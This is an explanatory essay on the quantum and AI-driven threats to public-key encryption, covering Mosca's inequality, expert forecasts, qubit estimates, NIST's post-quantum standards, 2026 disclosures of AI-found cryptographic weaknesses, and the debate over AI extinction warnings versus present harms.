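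A spy only has to store encrypted messages until a machine can decrypt them, and the victim notices nothing, so nobody can count these incidents the way they counted ransomware attacks. If a message sent in 2026 must stay secret until 2045, a machine built in 2040 that can break its encryption would expose the stored copy, and no fix to the encryption made after the message was sent could protect it.

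Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, turned this into a rule in 2013. It uses three periods, counted from today:

- *x* is how many years the data must stay secret.
- *y* is how many years it will take to migrate to new encryption (the lead time).
- *z* is how many years will pass before someone has a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, meaning one able to break the public-key encryption in wide use.

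Until the migration ends in year *y*, the organisation keeps sending data under the old encryption. The last of that data must stay secret for another *x* years, until year *x + y*. If the machine arrives before then, in year *z*, somebody can read at least some of the data while it still matters. Data is therefore at risk if *x + y > z*, which is Mosca's inequality.

By the same reasoning, anything sent in year *t* is exposed if *t + x > z*. Suppose data must stay secret for seven years (*x*), migration takes five and the machine arrives in ten (*z*). Everything sent between year 3 and year 5 is then exposed, and the organisation could have avoided this only by migrating within three years. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) calls *z − x* the maximum available migration time. If *x* is larger than *z*, even today's traffic is exposed.

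Strictly, *z* should cover any way of breaking the encryption, including mathematical weaknesses like those that AI models found in 2026. In practice, people apply the rule almost entirely to quantum computers.

### Putting dates into the rule

Nobody knows *z*, the time until a cryptographically relevant quantum computer exists, so Mosca's company has surveyed experts on quantum computing every year since 2019. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (Mosca and Piani, published in March 2026) gives answers from 26 experts, who on average put the chance of such a machine at 28 to 49 per cent within 10 years and 51 to 70 per cent within 15.

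These figures can be put into the inequality. A manufacturer that must keep its designs secret for five years and needs five years to migrate has *x + y* = 10, and therefore a 28 to 49 per cent chance that some of its data will be exposed. A hospital that needs ten years of secrecy and five years to migrate has *x + y* = 15, and a 51 to 70 per cent chance. If the chance rises evenly between the tenth and fifteenth years, each year of delay adds four to five percentage points to the risk.

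Public-key methods also produce digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or approved a software update. Most signatures need to be secure only while somebody is checking them, because a forger with a quantum computer in 2040 cannot log in to a bank in 2026. So *x* is close to zero, and the danger arises only if *y > z*. For a five-year migration, the risk depends on the chance of such a computer within five years, which the 2024 panel put at 14 per cent on its higher average. Key exchange should therefore usually come first. Stephen Farrell (2024), a computer scientist at Trinity College Dublin, wrote on a cryptography mailing list that new key exchange was worth adopting but that he wished people would "sit back and relax about signatures".

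Some signatures need to be replaced early. If a satellite checks its software updates against a key fixed in its hardware, *y* may be as long as the satellite's life. A contract may have to stand up in court in twenty years, so its *x* is not zero. Bitcoin is an extreme case, because its owners authorise payments with signatures and many of their public keys are visible to everyone. *Quantum Horizon* (Gershteyn and Alber, 2026) estimates that about 6 million coins are exposed in this way, and that about 2.3 million of these are dormant or lost, so no owner will ever move them to a safer account and their migration will never be complete.

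### How far to trust the experts' dates

Mosca and Piani have asked experts the same main question in the same words every year. The experts estimate how likely it is that, within 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, somebody will build a quantum computer able to factor a 2,048-bit number in less than 24 hours. For each period, they choose one of seven ranges, from under 1 per cent to over 99 per cent, with a middle range of 30 to 70 per cent.

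Mosca and Piani get the lower figure by averaging the bottom ends of the ranges that the experts chose, and the higher figure by averaging the top ends. The gap between 28 and 49 per cent therefore comes from the width of the ranges, and it is much narrower than the spread of the experts' opinions. The ten-year figures in the table below all use this method. They come from the 2024 and 2025 reports, the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2022* (Mosca and Piani, 2022), the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* and its *Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024).

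| Survey | Experts | Chance within ten years, lower average | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40 | 10% | 27% |
| 2023 | 37 | 17% | 31% |
| 2024 | 32 | 19% | 34% |
| 2025 (published March 2026) | 26 | 28% | 49% |

The lower average has nearly tripled since 2022, to 28 per cent, but much of the rise comes from the ten-year horizon moving from 2032 to 2035. The 2022 panel's lower averages were 10 per cent for 2032 and 31 per cent for 2037, which implies roughly 23 per cent for 2035 if the odds rose evenly. So about 13 of the 18 points are what we would expect if the experts had not changed their minds, and only about 5 reflect greater confidence that the machine is coming.

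A few confident experts also have a large effect on the averages. In 2024, 15 of the 32 experts put the ten-year chance below 5 per cent. Five put it above 70 per cent, and those five account for about two-thirds of the lower average of 19 per cent. The median was between 5 and 30 per cent. In the latest survey it rose to about 30 per cent, so the shift isn't due only to a few confident experts.

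The panel has shrunk, and its membership changes. Ivezic (2026), a consultant whose review of the latest survey shares its title, points out that two or three people changing their answers could now move the averages noticeably. None of the 26 experts is based in China, and most of those who gave a view thought secret research could shift the date by two years or more. One long-standing member has deliberately given roughly the same probabilities every year since 2019, which pushes the date back by a year each time. The security writer Bruce Schneier described this pattern in *Quantum Computing and Cryptography* (2018), noting that practical quantum computing always seems to be ten years away, "which means no one has any idea".

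Mosca also has a commercial interest in the answer as chief executive of evolutionQ, which conducts the survey and sells products that protect against quantum computers. The 2024 report discloses this. The survey's wording has stayed the same and the report publishes the distribution of answers, so readers can check the averages themselves. Some of the experts may also have an interest, since they build quantum computers and optimism attracts funding.

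The reports call the higher average "optimistic", which reflects the builders' point of view. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein noted in a 2025 mailing-list thread that a late arrival is bad for the people building the machines but good for security. The thread was about *The status of quantum computer development*, a study published by Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI. One of the people behind the study said there that they expected such machines within 16 years with high probability.

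Forecasts based on hardware give later dates than surveys do. Gershteyn and Alber combined the surveys, which centre on 2038 to 2040, with a model of how fast machines are growing, which centres on about 2052. Giving each equal weight, they estimate about a 17 per cent chance that the threat arrives by 2035 and a 30 per cent chance by 2040, well below the estimates from the surveys alone. They had no principled reason for equal weights, and other reasonable weights put the 2035 figure anywhere from 8 to 24 per cent.

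### The shrinking machine

The other way to estimate *z* is to work out how large a quantum computer the attack needs and compare it with those that exist. Real qubits make errors constantly, so engineers combine many of these physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit. In 2010 the estimate for breaking RSA-2048 was about a billion physical qubits, according to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026).

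*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) lowered the estimate to 20 million physical qubits, assuming one error in every 1,000 operations and a flat grid in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) kept those assumptions and lowered the estimate to under a million. It replaced most of the arithmetic on 2,048-bit numbers with arithmetic on 21-bit ones, which cut the number of logical qubits from about 6,200 to about 1,400. It also packs idle logical qubits more tightly, using 430 physical qubits for each instead of 1,352.

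Gidney saw no way to make another tenfold cut without changing the physical assumptions. Two 2026 papers changed them. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) uses denser error correction, which needs connections between qubits that are not neighbours. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) assumes a type of qubit designed so that one of the two main kinds of error almost never happens. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026) keeps Gidney's model and makes the calculation faster.

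| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Time | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, one error per 1,000 operations |
| Gidney, May 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | The same error rate, longer connections |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.1 days | Cat qubits with almost no bit-flips |
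| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | Under 1 million | 2.7 days | The same as Gidney |

The estimate of 22,593 qubits is based on the most demanding hardware. A cat qubit would have to go about 100 years without flipping between 0 and 1, far longer than anyone has measured. If the qubits went only about an hour between flips, the machine would need about 45,000 of them. Most of the researchers behind the estimate work at Alice & Bob, a company that builds cat qubits, and Webster and colleagues also work for a quantum computing company. Both groups state their assumptions in enough detail for competitors to challenge them.

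By mid-2026 the largest quantum computers had between 1,000 and 1,200 physical qubits, and researchers had demonstrated at most about 100 logical ones. Gershteyn and Alber assume that the size of the largest machine doubles every 1 to 2.5 years. At that pace, going from 1,200 qubits to 900,000 would take 10 to 24 years, and reaching 100,000 would take 6 to 16. Better designs on paper, which reduce the number of qubits needed, can therefore bring the date forward by three to eight years without any change in the machines. These estimates cover only size, and Gershteyn and Alber allow another 2 to 12 years for engineers to make a machine with enough qubits work reliably.

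The survey may understate the risk to the most valuable secrets because it uses a 24-hour test. A smaller machine that takes three days or a month fails that test, but a spy agency with a valuable recording could easily wait that long. Sharma and Lau's 16-hour version would pass, but it needs 3.2 million qubits on Gidney's assumptions. The survey also closed before the 2026 estimates appeared, and it does not cover elliptic curves, which protect much of today's web traffic. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that a machine with about 30,000 cat qubits could break them in an hour.

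### The sceptics' case

Peter Gutmann, a computer security researcher at the University of Auckland, made the best-known case against this planning in a talk, *Why Quantum Cryptanalysis is Bollocks*. It opens with Schwerer Gustav, a German gun that weighed 1,350 tons and needed at least 2,000 men. The Germans meant to use it against French forts in 1940, but it was not ready until 1942. Everyone important wanted to be involved with the gun, although it made little difference to the war.

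Gutmann argues that quantum computers have made no progress at factoring. Experimenters used versions of Shor's algorithm to factor 15 in 2001 and 21 in 2012. In 2025 Gutmann and a colleague replicated the published records with a 1981 home computer, an abacus and a dog trained to bark. In his summary of the talk, Gutmann describes it as an answer to "media hysteria" about a problem for which there is no evidence.

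Bernstein (2025) replied that the same logic, applied 70 years earlier, would have ruled out landing on the Moon. The comparison shows that a lack of early results doesn't make something impossible, but people could say the same for technologies that never worked. In a longer post on the cr.yp.to blog (2025), Bernstein reviews several arguments that quantum computers will not break RSA-2048 and recommends ignoring all of them.

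A more convincing reply is that progress in error correction is a better indicator than factoring records. Pappalardo and colleagues explain that without error correction a machine can carry out only thousands of operations, whereas factoring a 2,048-bit number takes billions. Factoring records will therefore stay tiny until error correction works on a large scale, and could then rise very quickly. There has been some progress in error correction, with Ivezic reporting that on Google's Willow chip a logical qubit lasted more than twice as long as the best physical one.

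This also makes it risky to wait for a clear sign, which was a reasonable strategy with ransomware. Pappalardo and colleagues propose an easier test, breaking outdated 512-bit key exchange, which would take 6,656 of their qubits. Breaking RSA-2048 would take 3.4 times as many. If machines doubled in size every 1 to 2.5 years, the public would get about two to four and a half years' warning. That may be too short for a large organisation to migrate, and any data that spies had already recorded would be exposed anyway.

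Gutmann also argues that security staff have bigger problems. APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, summarised this argument in *A load of old…* (2025) as a warning about putting effort into "one big investment". *Bollocks* (2025), a blog post that disputes Gutmann's view of quantum computers, agrees "pretty strongly" on this point, and its writer had often said that the weakness of public-key methods was not high on corporate security chiefs' lists of priorities. The concern is realistic, since Year 2000 repairs had delayed other security work at US agencies.

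Phillip Hallam-Baker, another sceptic, called all quantum computers physics experiments and expected anyone betting on them to lose money. Yet Hallam-Baker (2024) told Gutmann that the sceptical case was overstated, and put the chance that somebody would succeed at 1 per cent or more. Farrell thought the harm very unlikely but severe enough to justify adopting hybrid key exchange, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. Gidney takes the machines seriously but does not expect one large enough to be a threat by 2030. Gidney still supports the US government's proposed deadlines of 2030 and 2035, preferring security "to not be contingent on progress being slow".

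### Why the rule cannot set a budget

Under Mosca's inequality, there is a reason to worry if *x + y* is greater than *z*, but the size of the gap does not show how much a faster migration would help.

Suppose two organisations each need five years to migrate, and the machine arrives in ten. One must keep its data secret for 7 years, so *x + y* exceeds *z* by 2 years. The other must keep its data secret for 30 years, so the gap is 25 years. Finishing a year early would protect exactly one more year of data for either organisation, even though the second looks far more urgent. The benefit depends on how much that year's data is worth, which the inequality does not include.

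The rule also does not account for whether anyone would bother to decrypt the data. Web connections normally create a new key each time, and Pappalardo and colleagues' machine would take about an hour to break each key. Running continuously, it could open about 8,500 connections a year. Its owner would probably decrypt the messages of diplomats and weapons designers long before an ordinary company's invoices.

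Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital group would lose $50 million if somebody read its recorded traffic, and that there is a 5 per cent chance that someone with a suitable machine would have recorded the traffic and would bother to read it. On the survey's figures, the chance of such a machine within the hospital's 15 years is about 60 per cent, so the expected loss is $1.5 million. If the chance of a machine is instead 1 per cent, Hallam-Baker's minimum, the expected loss is $25,000.

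| Possible measure | Cost | Worth it at 60%? | Worth it at 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software update that adds hybrid key exchange | $20,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Search for every hidden use of the old encryption | $500,000 | Yes | No |
| Early replacement of all old equipment | $3 million | No | No |

The table assumes that each measure would prevent the whole loss, which favors the slower ones. Even so, a sixtyfold disagreement about the forecast changes only one of the three decisions. This is why Farrell could mostly agree with Gutmann and still want new key exchange. Price matters here as much as probability. Mosca and Piani also warn that mistakes made in a hurried migration could let in attackers who have only ordinary computers.

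Gutmann's point about ordinary attacks applies most to the $500,000 search. A hospital could spend the same money on offline backups and faster patching, which would start reducing its losses this year.

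## The move to post-quantum cryptography, 2016 to 2026

In 2005 the NSA, which sets encryption rules for the US government's most sensitive networks, urged organisations to move from RSA to elliptic curves, which need much smaller keys. In 2015 it changed its advice because of quantum computers. According to computer scientist Steven Bellovin's SMBlog post *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the NSA told anyone who had not yet moved to avoid spending much on it and to prepare for quantum-resistant methods instead. Nobody had yet agreed on these methods, so NIST ran an open competition to find some.

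### The NIST competition

NIST invited designs in December 2016 and accepted 69 for the first round. Cryptographers then spent years attacking one another's entries in public.

Most of the eventual winners use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In the most common lattice schemes, the public key is roughly a list of equations with small errors added. Suppose the secret is *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, and the key contains 3*a* + 4*b* = 29 and 4*a* + 5*b* = 37. Anyone can solve these with school algebra. But if the owner changes each total by one, to 30 and 36, the same algebra gives *a* = −6 and *b* = 12. Real keys have hundreds of unknowns and keep only the remainder of each total after division by a fixed number, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the secret from them.

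Designers keep the keys short by generating the equations in a regular pattern, so that one list of 256 numbers produces 256 equations. Cryptographers call the result a structured lattice. An attacker may find a way to exploit the pattern.

Two candidates failed late in the competition. In February 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens broke the smallest version of Rainbow, one of three finalists for signatures, by recovering a secret key in a weekend on a laptop. That July, NIST chose four winners and kept another design, SIKE, for further study. Within weeks Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Cryptographers had studied the idea behind SIKE for 11 years and the one behind Rainbow for 17.

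In August 2024, NIST published its first three post-quantum standards: ML-KEM for key exchange, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices. SLH-DSA relies on hash functions, which condense data into a short fingerprint. Cryptographers understand hash functions better than lattices, but SLH-DSA signatures can be tens of kilobytes long. In 2025, NIST picked HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as a future backup for ML-KEM.

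### The deadlines

In 2022 President Biden set 2035 as the federal target for moving to post-quantum cryptography. On 22 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set an earlier deadline for the most important systems. Two days later, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a memorandum from the White House budget office, gave agencies 120 days to submit a plan. Agencies must give priority to high-impact systems and those with highly sensitive data. They must also give high priority to replacing systems that cannot run the new methods.

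| Who | Target |
|---|---|
| US agencies, most important systems | Key exchange by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 |
| US agencies, everything else | 2035 |
| US national security systems | New purchases from 1 January 2027 |
| Britain | Highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, the rest by 2035 |
| European Union | Start by the end of 2026, high-risk systems by the end of 2030, most others by 2035 |
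| Google | 2029 |

Trump's order moved the federal transition deadline from 2035 to 2030 only for key exchange in the most important systems, although Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that the new deadline covered the whole transition. The order puts key exchange first because spies can record traffic now and decrypt it later.

### How far the move has got

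Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in December 2026 that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of the country's internet traffic (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). That is fast for standards just over two years old, but the figure is a poor measure of how many organisations have acted, because browser makers and large hosting companies switched on hybrid key exchange through ordinary software updates. Their users got the protection without deciding anything, much as small firms had benefited from their suppliers' Year 2000 corrections.

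Adoption looks much lower when measured by websites than by traffic. In June 2025 the security company F5 found that only about 9 per cent of the million most popular sites supported post-quantum key exchange. At the time, well over a third of human traffic on Cloudflare's network already used it.

Post-quantum signatures are far behind post-quantum key exchange. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, found the new key exchange, ML-KEM, in most web servers and browsers and in the messaging apps Signal and iMessage, whereas software libraries were only beginning to support the new signatures. Signatures are also harder to replace. Each connection is safer as soon as it adopts the new key exchange, but a forger can use any old key that a computer still trusts. Valsorda (2026) points out in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that new signatures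 protect a system only once it no longer trusts any vulnerable key.

Few people have estimated what the migration will cost. In July 2024 the White House estimated that it would cost federal agencies about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, excluding national security systems. That is close to the $8.5 billion they spent on the Year 2000 problem, before adjusting for inflation. The actual cost may well be higher, because the deadline has since moved and the first federal estimate for Year 2000 repairs was little more than a quarter of what they eventually cost.

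Most organisations gave the work low priority. In a 2025 poll of more than 2,600 security and technology professionals by the professional association ISACA, about 5 per cent said it was a high priority for their organisation in the near future. The finance executives interviewed for the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline 2025* all knew about the threat and agreed that clear orders from regulators would make financial institutions act immediately. Their estimates of when those orders would come ranged from one to five years.

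So the main obstacle was a lack of incentive, not ignorance. A bank that replaces its encryption early pays the full cost and gets no credit from customers, who cannot see the difference. Its staff could instead spend that time on ransomware or on flaws that CISA wants fixed within three days. Regulators can change these incentives, as auditors did before 2000, but a regulator that waited five years to issue its order would miss the 2030 deadlines.

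### What AI models found in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had weakened HAWK, a candidate in NIST's later contest for additional signature schemes. HAWK was the only lattice design among the nine remaining candidates, according to The Hacker News (2026). Earlier work had proved that finding a certain symmetry in such a lattice would make an attack on the scheme possible, but not whether HAWK's lattice had one that could feasibly be found. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model found one.

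The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher supervising the model was not an expert on lattices, and human reviewers had missed the symmetry in two rounds of review over two years. The attack cuts the work of breaking the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and doubling the key size would restore the lost strength. But HAWK's appeal was its efficiency, so larger keys would remove much of the reason to choose it.

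The same model also sped up an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used secret-key cipher, by 200 to 800 times. The weakened form uses seven of the cipher's ten rounds, and the attack would still require 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which nobody could obtain. The model found the method in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month confirming it.

A more worrying result for the new standards came on 30 November, when Anthropic published papers on lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the papers contain a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, including the kind that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. The computation the algorithm needs grows far more slowly than cryptographers had thought possible as the blocks of equations get larger. If it doubled with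 each extra equation in a block, going from 256 to 512 equations would square it. With Anthropic's method, the increase is much smaller.

At the sizes in use, though, the new method is far worse than known attacks. It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the standards. The standards also gain strength by adding more blocks of 256 equations instead of enlarging the blocks, so the slow growth does not carry over directly to them. The group recommended continuing the migration, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far fewer resources. It also expected somebody to improve the attack soon. According to Otto, Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run.

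### The December warnings

Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call the same day.

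Whitehouse, who called the discovery behind the warning new and valid, told journalists on 3 December that it concerned different algorithms from those in the lattice papers, ones people were already using, and was "not in the same ballpark". Some early coverage had linked the warning to the lattice papers, a natural guess given the timing. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

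| Announced in 2026 | What it weakens | In use? | What an attacker would need | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | HAWK signatures | No, a candidate | An ordinary computer, for the smallest version only | Published |
| 28 July | AES with seven rounds | No, a weakened form | An impossible number of chosen messages | Published |
| 30 November | Structured lattices | Yes, in ML-KEM and ML-DSA | A quantum computer of absurd size | Published |
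| 2 to 5 December | Some current cryptography | Yes | Not disclosed | Withheld |

The two companies have not named the algorithms, described the attack or said exactly when they found it. They have also not published how much computation the attack needs, which matters most to anyone setting priorities. The best known non-quantum attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve, the size that protects most web connections, takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If, to take an invented figure, a government could carry out a billion billion steps a second, it would need about 11 trillion years to break one key. With a new method that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, it would need 40,000 years, and cryptographers would still call the curve broken. With one that took 2⁸⁰ steps, it would need two weeks.

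Outsiders have tried to work out the target from the NSA's advice. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, noticed that the NSA told organisations to look for every elliptic curve except two larger ones, and accepted RSA and one of those larger curves, P-384, as temporary measures. He concluded that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, cautions that the NSA usually recommends one algorithm from each family, so leaving one out does not mean it is insecure.

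Google's actions are better evidence. Its Chrome browser plans to stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on P-256, the most common of the smaller curves, from 15 March 2027, according to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026). A browser maker would not normally impose that much work on other companies at three months' notice without a strong reason. The same post quotes Bruce Schneier, who had heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' sense. Valsorda's guess is therefore probably right, but nobody in a position to know has confirmed it. Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been briefed, told people to assume that RSA was in danger too.

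A weakness here is harder to keep secret than an ordinary software flaw, because the repair takes years instead of days. Two companies found weaknesses independently within a few months, so a third could probably do the same, and it might not report them. OpenAI's management also seems to have worried about going further. Its chief research officer had told staff to stop using AI on problems that might break cryptography, according to a report in The Information that int08h quotes. The joint statement defends such testing of models, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time.

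US agencies said jointly that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", which does not rule out a narrow one. The NCSC kept its timetable but said that its deadlines "aren't optional". Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, brought their own migrations forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. That is the clearest sign of how seriously they take the discovery, although AI companies also have unusually valuable secrets to protect and many engineers to do the work.

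### Whether the ranking was reasonable

NIST started its competition to prepare for quantum computers, none of which can break RSA yet. But Anthropic and OpenAI have apparently weakened the older methods that NIST set out to replace, and the new standards rely on different mathematics. Preparing for quantum computers has therefore proved useful against a different threat.

Without that head start, the response would have been much slower. The competition took almost eight years from the first call to the first standards, so one that began in December 2026 at the same pace would finish in 2034. Governments could have run a shorter competition, but cryptographers broke Rainbow and SIKE only in the sixth year, so a two-year contest might have made one of them a standard.

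The organisations that had moved fastest were partly lucky. The AI models could have found a practical flaw in structured lattices instead, and those organisations would then have needed help first. HAWK came uncomfortably close to that outcome. The December findings also don't support any particular forecast for quantum computers, so they neither strengthen nor weaken Gutmann's doubts about the machines.

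Still, the programme could be justified in 2016 without foreseeing AI. Nobody has proved that factoring or the elliptic-curve problem is hard, and almost all secure traffic depended on one or the other. That alone made a backup worth having, and the competition cost very little compared with the value of the traffic it could protect. The prospect of quantum computers persuaded governments to pay for it.

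The case is less clear for individual organisations that put the work off. Bellovin observes in SMBlog that the NSA, unlike most people, has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years. A hospital or government ministry that left its key exchange unchanged has probably let spies record traffic that they may now be able to read earlier than expected. It could have avoided this with a software update, so its delay is hard to defend. A retailer that postponed an expensive search for every old signature key has lost little so far. Even Valsorda, who wants to put the migration ahead of everything else in cryptography, accepts that flaws that let attackers run their own programs on a machine might matter more.

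### The value of being able to swap algorithms

Cryptographic agility is the ability to change encryption methods with little disruption. Vought tells agencies to build it into all their systems, and notes that it helps with any future weakness as well as with quantum computers. Programmers keep the choice of algorithm in a settings file instead of writing it into each program. Computers at both ends of a connection must also be able to agree on a method both support, and the devices that store keys must accept keys of different kinds and sizes.

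Suppose a bank needs five years to replace its digital signatures because hundreds of programs assume one particular method. If it moves the choice of method into settings files during the work, the first change may still take five years, but the next might take a month. The bank can then wait for evidence about the next threat, as with the one-month repair in the invented example at the start, instead of guessing whether the next emergency will come from quantum computers, AI or a graduate student's discovery.

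Cryptographic agility, the ability to replace algorithms quickly, works much better for signatures than for secrets, because replacing the key exchange cannot protect messages that a spy has already recorded. An agile organisation that handles long-lived secrets must still choose a strong method in advance.

Agility also has drawbacks. When two computers negotiate which method to use, an attacker may be able to push them towards the weakest one they both accept, so Vought's memorandum tells agencies to ensure that devices can refuse weak methods. Some equipment, such as certain satellites, cannot change methods at all. Swapping also requires a suitable alternative, so the Cryptography Incident Review Group wants NIST to standardise more designs built on different mathematics, even if they are somewhat less efficient.

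### The risk of moving too fast

In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE, a post-quantum key exchange, on real web connections. Castryck and Decru broke it three years later. If the companies had used SIKE alone, anyone who had recorded those connections could now read them with an ordinary computer. The recordings stayed secure because the companies had combined SIKE with an elliptic-curve key exchange.

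| Key exchange | If someone breaks elliptic curves | If someone breaks ML-KEM |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve alone | The attacker can read the data | The data stays secret |
| ML-KEM alone | The data stays secret | The attacker can read the data |
| Hybrid of both | The data stays secret | The data stays secret |

Structured lattices have had more study than SIKE, but they are much younger than RSA, which dates from 1978. According to a June 2026 post on the cr.yp.to blog, a quantum computer could efficiently break a well-known 2009 encryption system built on the same kind of structure. ML-KEM uses that structure in a form that the attack does not cover. In April 2024 a researcher announced a fast quantum attack on lattices, but it contained a serious error. Schneier wrote in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (2024) that the claim did not surprise him, because he thought cryptographers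 had not analyzed lattices enough to be confident in them. Another such claim appeared in August 2026, and three researchers refuted it by the 15th, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026).

Installation mistakes are a more ordinary danger. Ryan advised organisations already using the new standards to do nothing about the lattice papers, because hurriedly changing keys could expose more data than the papers did. That advice came out the day before the NSA's warning and did not concern the older methods. Organisations still using those have more reason to move, but they can work in a sensible order, starting with the software updates that switch on hybrid key exchange.

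Official advice on hybrids has changed quickly. Vought's June memorandum called them an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". In December the NSA accepted hybrid key exchange for organisations that needed it, contrary to all its earlier recommendations, according to Valsorda.

But if 256-bit curves are the ones that AI has weakened, the most common hybrid offers less protection against a flaw in ML-KEM, because it pairs ML-KEM with a curve of that size. The hybrid is still at least as hard to break as ML-KEM alone, if programmers implement it correctly. Anyone with secrets to keep for decades would do better to pair ML-KEM with a larger curve now and prepare to pair it later with HQC, which quantum computers are not known to threaten.

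## Warnings about AI: future and present harms, and the forecasting record so far

Cryptographers disagree about when a quantum computer will break today's encryption, but they agree on what it would break. People who warn about AI disagree about which harms matter most. Some give priority to possible catastrophes, including human extinction. Others think such talk draws attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and fake sexual images.

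### Extinction warnings from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months, but none did. In May leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People often support this view with a survey finding that the median machine-learning researcher saw a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction, which Hoes and Gilardi (2025) also cite in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The statement ranked the threat but gave no probability or date and mentioned no particular defence.

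On 28 July 2026, people working at AI companies issued a newer appeal, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported a day later that more than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta had signed it, and by 2 August Willison (2026) put the number of signatures at 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They feared that competition would keep every company racing while AI took over more of the research and sped it up. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

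In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi pointed out that the employees were not asking anyone to slow down yet. They see the need for lead time as urgent because they want a way of slowing down to exist before anyone knows whether it will be needed.

### The argument that extinction talk is a distraction

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on bias in AI, answered the March 2023 letter within days, together with three co-authors of an earlier paper on language models. They called the risks it described hypothetical and pointed instead to the exploitation of workers, the mass copying of people's data and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted rules requiring those companies to be open about their systems and accountable for them. In June, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", a phrase that *Big bang, low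 bar* quotes and disputes.

Gebru still held this view in an October 2026 interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. Gebru wanted companies held liable under existing laws and called their warnings "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit the industry. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that executives who warn that their product could wipe out humanity are also advertising how powerful it is. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption leaves out data centres and military AI. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticises treating superintelligence as inevitable.

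These critics mostly write from the political left, but the left is divided. On the day Lennard's article appeared, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the distraction argument. According to the argument, talk of extinction attracts investment, gives technology executives the leading role in policy debates, and focuses companies' publicity and politicians' bills on the future, so present harms get less attention.

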